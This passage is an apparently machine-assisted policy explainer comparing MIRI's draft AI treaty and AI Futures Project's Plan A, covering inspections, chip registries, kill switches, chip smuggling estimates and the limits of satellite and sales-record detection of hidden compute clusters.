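A request for inspection is a public accusation, and a government needs some courage to accuse a powerful country when inspectors may find nothing. Under MIRI's rule, a government would take the same risk and would also have to persuade the accused country. The record could still support MIRI's rule. No government has used an almost automatic inspection right in 28 years, so adopting a weaker one may make little difference. The stronger right may also have deterred cheating without being used, though no one can show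 this.

Practical preparation also matters, because inspectors can't reach a site within a day if they are waiting for a visa. By May 2025, about a quarter of the OPCW's members had not arranged the two-year visas that the treaty requires. Of the 193 members, 51 hadn't said where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 hadn't told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. Inspectors of AI sites would face the same obstacles unless governments settled these details before the agreement took effect.

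They would also need reliable funding. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States hadn't paid its share, and it was considering a pause in its work to destroy banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Under MIRI's draft, only the members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so if the United States fell behind again, China would be the only other government obliged to contribute.

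Syria also shows how slowly a case can move. In April 2020, an OPCW team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017, AFP reported. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 (policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, 2025). Inspectors were still finding dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions in May 2026, this time with the help of the Syrian authorities (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Members restored Syria's vote that July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The suspension came four years after the attack, but a hidden cluster could break MIRI's training cap within days or weeks.

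### What the two intelligence services could add

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently of the Council, using their own intelligence services and all the information that the technical body collected. Neither would need permission to watch the other with satellites or signals interception. Every member would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately conceal anything from it, so camouflaging a data center would break the agreement even if inspectors never entered the building.

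This makes the veto less damaging. If China refused to open the warehouse near Chengdu, the American government could watch it more closely and would treat the refusal as a warning sign. Beijing would know this, and might prefer to let inspectors in if it had nothing to hide there.

But a satellite can't count the chips inside a building, and analysts can be wrong. Evidence can also be hard to share because it often reveals how a government got it. If the CIA learned about the warehouse from an engineer who worked there, showing the evidence to the Council would mean showing it to the engineer's government. The draft promises whistleblowers secrecy, asylum and protection for their families, which would help those who left the country in time.

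Other member states would gain much less from this arrangement. Few have intelligence services that could check on the United States or China, and the draft gives them no right to see the unfiltered information those two countries would receive. They would mostly have to trust that the rivalry between the two would expose any cheating. That seems reasonable as long as the rivalry continues, but it would fail if both governments cheated and kept quiet about each other.

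### After a violation

If inspectors found a forbidden training run, the Council would decide whether the country had violated the agreement. It could then require closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage and military strikes. Since the Council works by consensus, it could presumably never rule against the United States or China.

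Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to start, could take protective actions on its own, without a vote. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then disrupt the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the facility.

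Under the draft, these attacks would have to be necessary and proportionate, and governments couldn't use them as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a regime. The attacker would publish a statement naming its targets and explaining what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate or treat a proper protective action as aggression. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker on the Council could presumably block any criticism.

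MIRI's researchers say they included these provisions because the threat of force is central to the agreement, and stating it clearly makes it a better deterrent. Spelling out the conditions for using force might also prevent some abuses, since governments have attacked weapons programs without any treaty that allowed it.

An attack would need less agreement than an inspection. A government would need credible information to request an inspection and credible evidence to launch an attack, two similar-sounding standards, but only the inspection would need the Council's consent. If Beijing refused to open the warehouse, Washington could legally sabotage it under the agreement but could not legally inspect it, even though an inspection might show that the building was full of ordinary servers.

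The threat is also least believable against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. MIRI's researchers cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built them, has faced sanctions, and MIRI's researchers admit that these didn't stop its program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each would be much more hesitant to bomb a data center in the other.

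A country could also leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable, and it would remain a legitimate target if it later tried to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice and places no similar obligations on departing countries. The United States seems very unlikely to declare that its supreme interests require it to leave, as the withdrawal clause demands, and then destroy most of the world's AI chips. MIRI's researchers mention stronger options they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each of the two powers permanently disable the other's clusters.

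### Countries that never join

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing abroad, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, argues that a coalition could prevent this without persuading every country to join. Its main reason is that the export rules in Article VI would leave countries outside the coalition short of chips.

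Under the draft agreement, countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Countries that stayed out might face sanctions and a ban on selling their AI services to members. Research rules would still apply to people who moved abroad, so an American engineer who left to work on superintelligence could face arrest, while one who stayed might get a funded job in safer research. If all this failed, protective actions against a project outside the coalition would be as legitimate as those against one inside it.

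The argument is fairly persuasive for most countries, because one with only a few thousand old chips and no way to buy more would have little chance of outpacing the best existing models soon. However, the team lists several problems with its plan. Outsiders could keep improving their methods and so need fewer chips, though the team thinks a rogue state would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. A few dozen leading researchers moving to one country could shorten that time. Member states could also secretly move forbidden work to countries that no inspector visits.

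The coalition could also collapse if members learned that an outsider was close to superintelligence and doubted that they could stop it in time. They might then abandon the agreement and use their own chips to race. They would have far more hardware than the outsider, so a small project abroad could restart the competition that the agreement was meant to end.

MIRI's team hopes for membership at least as broad as that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them after joining. The world has so far survived those four exceptions, but MIRI's researchers believe it would not survive a single superintelligence. By their reasoning, the coalition would have to do better than the treaty it takes as its model.

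Attacking a country outside the agreement would also be more dangerous than attacking a member, because members would have promised in advance not to treat a protective action as aggression. If the outside country had nuclear weapons, as India and Pakistan do, the coalition would have to rely on sanctions and sabotage, and on having correctly estimated how much time it had.

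## Plan A: a chip registry for a slowdown instead of a halt

MIRI's draft would freeze AI development until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China track chips almost as closely but let development continue at a speed both governments accept.

AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. It published the sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group calls its proposal Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the year-by-year story, the two governments strike a deal in the late 2020s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at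 everything and also faster and cheaper (Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, a podcast from August 2026). This is slightly stricter than requiring AI to beat people at all cognitive tasks.

The forecasters give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan.

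Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and a little of the sequel, explained the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He defended its chip rules in another post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He wants governments to adopt the plan, and his cost figures are a supporter's guesses.

### Whitesites and public training logs

In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models convinces the American government that it can't control events while it is racing China. The president proposes joint rules, and China accepts, partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

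The two governments would start with new chips, telling the few companies that design and make them to ship only to licensed customers. They would then locate the existing chips and move them to "whitesites", data centers that the other side's auditors may enter. Auditors in the factories would check that new chips went to whitesites too. Other countries would join later with little say over the rules, but in return they would get data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth.

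| Who | Duties under Plan A |
|---|---|
| Chip factories | Register with the government and admit inspectors |
| Buyers of chips | Register, admit inspectors and get permission before reselling |
| All data centers | Register, pass inspections that include strong protection against cyberattack, and eventually run software that lets either government halt the chips |
| Data centers that train AI | Also publish basic facts such as the size of training runs, and prove that they are running the code they declared |

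Data centers that only answer customers' questions would work much as they do now, and the conversations would stay private. Those that train models would publish logs of their activity, including the methods they used. Kokotajlo prefers this to visits by government auditors because a company could do a month of forbidden work between monthly visits, or pass it off as safety research to an official who wasn't an expert. Rival companies would read the logs as they appeared and have a strong incentive to complain about violations.

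MIRI's draft, by contrast, would keep developers' code and data from the public. Public logs are harder to corrupt, but any secret project can learn from them.

Inspectors would still have to check that nobody was training models in a data center meant for customers. The forecasters want engineers to build kits that would restrict existing chips to inference. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions released the day after the scenario, says that parts of this work are under way. The forecasters expect the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organizations developing the technology, thinks it could be ready in one or two years.

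Friedman is more doubtful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The group's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman also argues that both governments would have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes, although supporters call the deal "trustless", meaning it would hold even if each side expected the other to cheat.

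### Where the 98.5 percent comes from

Alexander writes that under the plan, each government could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were in whitesites. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large, easy-to-find sites owned by big companies. Auditors would trace the remaining chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

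The target depends on how many chips a determined cheater could hide. In a supplement on covert projects, the forecasters assume that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. They give an 80 percent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. Their median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project later.

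The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the median forecast of what China could hide is 0.75 percent of the total. The 98.5 percent figure seems to be based on the high end of the forecast range, rounded. If the forecasters considered values above and below their range equally likely, there is about a one in ten chance that China could hide more than the high end.

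The forecasters in the supplement estimated a share of the world's compute, while Alexander describes a share of China's. If China still had about 10 percent of the world's AI compute in 2029, then 1.4 percent of the world's total would be about 14 percent of China's. The United States could therefore be confident about 98.5 percent of all chips and still be unsure about one in seven Chinese chips. The share of the world's total matters more for the plan, because a secret project would be competing with the whole legal industry. But an American president defending the deal in Congress might find the share of China's compute harder to explain.

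Recent smuggling shows the limits of sales records. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, but the median estimate of the true total is 660,000, so investigators have no record of how most of the chips got there. The 660,000 were about 3 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. They would be only 0.3 percent of the scenario's 2029 stock, but 3 percent of that stock would be more than 6 million H100-equivalents, four times the forecasters' median. Beijing could declare smuggled chips like any others, but American auditors would have trouble telling whether it had declared all of them.

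### Why a moving limit can tolerate missing chips

A plan that allowed for 1.5 million missing H100-equivalents could not enforce MIRI's training cap, because at the speeds MIRI assumes, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes.

Plan A can tolerate the loss because the United States and China would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, so a hidden project would have to overtake companies that were also improving. The forecasters' best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold makes AI-driven progress in AI six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. They calculate that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

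Kokotajlo has a further argument for people who doubt that estimate. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with vastly more chips, could probably get there within months, so the world would be in much greater danger without a deal. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, a small cluster isn't much of a threat. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to no deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would work if small clusters turned out to be powerful.

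Under Plan A, new chips would go only to whitesites, so each year's production would also shrink the hidden share of the total. The 1.5 million hidden chips would fall from 0.75 percent of the total to less than 0.2 percent once the legal stock had quadrupled.

The main danger is that a hidden project would copy methods published by companies operating legally. According to a reply under the group's list of research questions, unlike compute, algorithms spread to covert projects. The forecasters therefore want the ceiling to rise mostly through extra chips, with tight limits on new methods.

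The advantage of a rising limit would also end when the limit stopped rising. In the scenario, both governments pause in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the top human experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make more powerful AI safe. A hidden project could then catch up, as it could under MIRI's ban, although the legal companies would be running far more AI systems.

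Kokotajlo argues against a complete halt, which his group calls Plan S, because a large secret project would eventually build something dangerous while the legal ones were paused. Alexander adds that arms control agreements don't last forever. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Alexander wants to get the benefits of a deal within a decade or two, before it breaks down. Kokotajlo says he might support a halt instead if it proved more feasible and more stable than Plan A.

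The registry would also help enforce limits on economic growth. In the scenario, AI makes the economy grow so quickly that governments limit growth to about one doubling a year, partly by capping compute and making companies trade for permits. The revenue pays for a dividend to citizens. The cap and permits would give companies with no interest in superintelligence a financial reason to hide chips.

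### Switches in the other side's hands

Allowing the chip stock to grow makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is a year away from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. By 2033 it would have so many more chips that it might be only a month away. If the deal broke down then, the race would be much faster than the one the deal had prevented.

His remedy is to let each country disable the data centers that the other has built since the deal began. American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. This is like Aguirre's expiring licence, but with a foreign rival controlling the renewal. MIRI estimates that robust versions of such locks might not exist until late 2030, but companies in the scenario start scaling up again in January 2030. Alexander says governments could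 use cruder kill switches until the software is ready.

The plan has a low-tech alternative for politicians who don't trust the locks. The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. In a crisis, each could seize the other's data centers, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before handing them over. Kokotajlo thinks a seizure would be much less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at northern Virginia. He says the two governments could pick another country if Canada refused.

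Neither government would use its switch lightly, since it would expect to lose its own new data centers in return. The forecasters intend this, because they don't want anyone shutting down chips over a tariff. But Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked whether the losses might be too great for the threat to work. A government could break the deal and bet that its rival wouldn't wreck its own economy to stop it.

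Kokotajlo conceded that this could happen. He imagined a new American president who favors AI, and companies with a plausible but unproven case that superintelligence would be safe. Other governments might be too afraid of the economic damage to act, and the United States would go ahead. He still thinks that outcome is better than the present situation, because the world would have had several more years to examine the companies' case.

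The researcher Tom Davidson has proposed limiting the number of chips while letting software improve. A country that left the deal would then need time to build data centers before it could race. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Kokotajlo's group also admits, in its list of research questions, that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than its own plan.

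### The surveillance objection

Soon after the plan came out, several critics said its chip rules amounted to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They worried that governments would need sweeping powers to find and watch every chip, and would keep those powers for other purposes.

Alexander compares the rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies in the United States must register, admit inspectors and guard their stock, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and few people would call the country a dystopia because of it. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He expects the rules to raise chip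 prices by perhaps a few percent and to move the industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory annoyance. A chip expert he consulted estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison works well for paperwork but less well for enforcement. Controlled medicines often reach the illegal market, and the system keeps operating. A chip regime that had to account for 98.5 percent of the stock could tolerate much less leakage, and investigators looking for the last few percent might want wiretaps and searches that pharmacy regulators don't need. Drug inspectors also don't work for a foreign rival, and no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy.

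Alexander also argues that Washington already has stricter chip rules than the critics realize. In January 2026, he writes, the Trump administration began requiring AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to prove that those customers check their own customers. Chipmakers must certify the physical security of their customers' customers, and certify that buyers have promised not to disclose the parameters of models trained on the chips without telling the US government. An outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. Alexander knows of no critic of Plan A who objected to any of these rules.

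By his account, though, the rules were part of a decision to sell certain chips to China. That suggests they are conditions on exports, while Plan A would impose similar duties on American companies at home and let Chinese auditors into their buildings. Rules can also be much milder in practice than on paper. FDD (2026) reported in June that new Commerce Department guidance would, until further notice, let firms keep using controlled hardware they had bought without a licence. The guidance didn't mention any duty for chipmakers to check that their orders weren't going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries.

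His last comparison is with chatbots. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities. Plan A would forbid companies from retaining data from consumer AI, so in that respect people would have more privacy than now.

MIRI's researchers respond differently to the fear of authoritarian power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft agreement, list misuse by malicious actors among the dangers of building superintelligence too early. By that reasoning, a halt is itself a safeguard, because it denies the most powerful tool of control to every government, including the two that enforce the ban. The draft also exempts small sets of chips, so inspectors would have little reason to enter people's homes. This is a reasonable answer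 to fears about superintelligence but a less complete answer to fears about the enforcers, since MIRI's draft would send China's government unfiltered reports on data centers all over the world.

Rodriguez raised the same worry with Kokotajlo, asking whether a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse the powers in Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks the plan makes dictatorship less likely. He thinks the greatest danger is one company or government getting far ahead of everyone else, and that without runaway progress, a six-month lead wouldn't be enough to take over the world. Public training logs would also make it hard for anyone to build a chatbot that secretly steered users toward a favored candidate.

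### What supporters concede

After 2030, Plan A would have the United States and China stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody would search computers for older models, but Alexander accepts that the ban would still reduce freedom.

He defends it partly on security grounds. The US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back once the company promised extra safeguards. A company can't add safeguards to a model that people have already downloaded. Giving up open-weight models might also be a small loss, because today's cost more than $100 million to train and a comparable one in 2030 might cost $10 billion. Few companies would spend that much on a model they gave away.

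In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that anyone with enough chips could build something similar. The forecasters predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less optimistic because a government could ban open-weight models but never make companies publish their research, which would leave power more concentrated than before. Critics who fear a surveillance state might find this a stronger objection to raise with him.

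The forecasters also concede that consumer electronics might eventually need limits. They estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, far too many to enlist in secret. But if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might have to cap it and make manufacturers trade for permits, or require phone and laptop chips that can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI speeds up the economy as much as the forecasters expect. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence to own a laptop, though laptops might cost more.

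It may also become harder to define consumer hardware. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wrote that they would buy AI chips for home use if the chips were anywhere near affordable. Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the computing power of an H100 would cost about $1,000 in 2032, and the two governments would have to decide whether people could keep a machine that powerful at home.

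## Finding undeclared clusters

A chip registry can help inspectors check the chips listed on it, but it can't reveal unlisted chips. All four plans fail if enough chips are missing from the registry. Under *A Narrow Path*, a company that never applies for a licence avoids inspection. Engineers can install Aguirre's locks only on chips they can find. MIRI's training cap is so low that a modest hidden cluster could exceed it within days, and Plan A's timetable depends on an estimate of how much compute a cheater would have.

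Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Inspectors can monitor known chips individually, and governments could, in the worst case, close the handful of factories that make new ones. But smaller hidden clusters are harder to detect and fit in more buildings.

If no new chips escape monitoring, the search only has to cover chips that already exist when the agreement begins. If the agreement began at the end of 2026 and sales had kept to the trend, that would be about 50 million H100-equivalents.

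### How long a hidden cluster would need

MIRI's researchers judge the danger by the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. The table uses their assumptions that a skilled operator gets about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second from an H100 and that all the chips work on a single run. MIRI's cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, while Aguirre's cap and the ban in *A Narrow Path* are both set at 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
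|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |

Suppose China hid 1.5 percent of its chips, the share that Plan A's supporters think auditors might fail to trace. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had imported legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives about 1.9 million, and 1.5 percent of that is about 28,000. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 10 hours and 10²⁷ in about 14 months.

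China probably has more chips now. If its stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, like the world's, it would have about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Of those, 1.5 percent would be about 70,000, enough to reach MIRI's cap in 4 hours and Aguirre's in five and a half months.

The same percentage would let the United States hide far more chips. If it holds 72 percent of the world's AI compute, the share it has bought since 2022, then 1.5 percent of its stock is about 540,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in half an hour and 10²⁷ in three weeks. China would therefore have good reason to ask for a limit on the number of missing chips instead of a percentage.

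A cheater could split the 28,000 chips among three buildings. Each building would hold fewer than the roughly 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably detect, and each could exceed MIRI's cap in about 30 hours.

### Why large sites are easy to find

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building must remove. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Supplying that much power takes large transmission lines and substations, which are visible even in public satellite images. The waste heat shows up in infrared satellite images. MIRI's researchers believe that intelligence agencies already know where most sites of this size are and could probably find those with around 10,000 chips.

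A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment makes it detectable. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

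An operator with 1,000 chips can cool them with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit into a 12-meter shipping container, and ordinary air-conditioning units can cool them. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings have such units, so satellite images would show nothing unusual.

The best public test of satellite detection used a small sample. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published software that classifies data centers, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every site in his sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than public efforts have.

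False alarms could also outnumber the inspections available. If a country has a million commercial and industrial buildings and the software wrongly flags one in every thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false leads. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, so analysts would need other evidence to shorten the list.

Electricity records could help narrow the list of suspected sites, because data centers run around the clock while most businesses use less power at night. If the records cleared 98 percent of 1,000 suspected sites, inspectors could visit the remaining 20 in a year. But many ordinary businesses also use power steadily, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. MIRI's researchers suggest inspecting every aluminum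 smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data center.

Electricity use is much less helpful for finding small sites. Analysts estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Millions of other businesses also use 0.1 megawatts.

The amount of compute that fits under 10 megawatts is also growing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site using chips three years newer than the H100 would have the computing power of about 40,000 H100s and could exceed MIRI's cap in seven hours. The cooling towers would look the same in satellite images, so more compute could go undetected every year.

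All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. A government could disguise a data center, put it underground or generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are little use for searching a whole country.

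### Methods that work on small sites

Investigators have to find smaller clusters through people and paperwork. MIRI's researchers rated each method by cluster size, with separate ratings for a government searching its own territory and for foreigners checking that government's work. The table gives the ratings for foreign verification and shows whether each method needs the suspected government's help.

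| Method | Where MIRI's researchers rate it very useful | Does it need the suspected government's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 H100-equivalents and above | Not for satellites, usually for aircraft |
| Electricity use | 10,000 and above | Yes, for utility records |
| Inspections | 100 and above | Yes |
| Sales records | 16 and above | Partly, since many sellers are abroad |
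| Whistleblowers | 16 and above | No |
| Interviews and spies | Nowhere, but somewhat useful at every size | Yes for interviews, no for spies |

A government looking for chips in its own country can use far more of these methods. It can require owners to report their chips, demand sales records, question the technicians who install cooling systems, and send undercover officers to pose as buyers. Foreign governments can do little of this without its permission. Satellites don't need its cooperation, but they can't reliably detect clusters of fewer than about 10,000 chips. Whistleblowers and spies can expose much smaller clusters without its cooperation, but only if someone with inside knowledge shares it.

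*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers ten ways to detect forbidden training and data centers. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, while others need its approval. The paper recommends combining methods because none is foolproof. In countries that never join an agreement, investigators might have only the methods that need no approval. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that monitoring such countries would be most expensive early on, when the fewest members would be sharing the cost.

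Sales records are the best starting point for finding small clusters because almost every chip has passed through traceable sellers. These include chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. MIRI's researchers expect that even a secret government program probably bought its chips this way. They suggest letting foreign inspectors check samples of the records instead of all of them.

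The paper rates sales records as very useful to foreign inspectors for finding clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips, but only somewhat useful to domestic authorities for finding clusters of 16 to 100. Domestic authorities would have the complete records, so it is hard to see how a foreign inspector with a sample could do better. The domestic rating seems more realistic, and it suggests that sales records may not be enough to find the smallest clusters.

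Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent of the total, more than three times the share Plan A allows for. It would also be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster.

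An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also looking at companies that supply other data center equipment, because a cluster needs much more than chips. It recommends that inspectors check the design of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

The study also warns that inspections for secret clusters would become less effective if developers learned to train models across many small sites. Whistleblower reports and records of who has handled each chip could still work, because neither depends on the size of a site.

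Small chip purchases can also go unnoticed in large orders. For its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips for about $1.7 million. Many restricted Nvidia chips were part of large orders covering many products and sellers, which made them harder for American regulators to notice.

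C4ADS found purchases of 56 chips without anyone's permission, which is encouraging for investigators in one sense. But that is very few chips, and the buyers had put the orders in writing. If such purchases became illegal in China, fewer buyers would leave a contract to find.

### What smuggling reveals about detection

Chip smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of these methods, because governments, manufacturers and journalists have been trying to find the missing chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 combines two calculations, one based on indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legal channels and the other on sales within China.

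For the first calculation, Epoch AI listed alleged cases adding up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). The calculation gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

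The second calculation multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one probably sold. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024 and spoken to some of them. After adding an allowance for chips that never went through a dealer, Epoch AI got a median of 700,000.

The two results are fairly close and consistent with other estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents (range 194,000 to 1.3 million). But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS one and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its sales calculation. The researchers also relied on much of the same reporting.

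Two cases account for about 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of chips to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That left 50,000 chips, or roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, unaccounted for.

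The Megaspeed case shows how counting chips can work in practice. Comparing deliveries with what was in the buildings revealed enough unaccounted-for chips to exceed MIRI's cap in two and a half hours. The comparison didn't show where those chips had gone, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

A visit by the manufacturer isn't much protection either. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer. Epoch AI reports that the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to check that the equipment had been installed properly, but still counts all 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

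Public discovery can also take a long time. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Officials may therefore know about more cases than outsiders do, which is one reason Epoch AI gives for the uncertainty in its detection rate.

A secret state cluster could be harder or easier to find than smuggled chips. Reporters found smugglers because they have to advertise to customers, and a government program doesn't need to advertise. But selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China, so Chinese police have had no reason to stop it. Under an agreement that China wanted to keep, they would be looking for the chips too. If China wanted to cheat, the smuggled chips would be a convenient supply, since no manufacturer's records would show that they were in China.

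### What open-source mapping can find

Public mapping of data centers has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI catalogue of sites holding 15 percent of the world's AI chips, and by September 2026 Epoch's project covered an estimated 44 percent. Researchers start with news reports, databases and rumors, then confirm each site's location and size with permits, company documents and satellite images.

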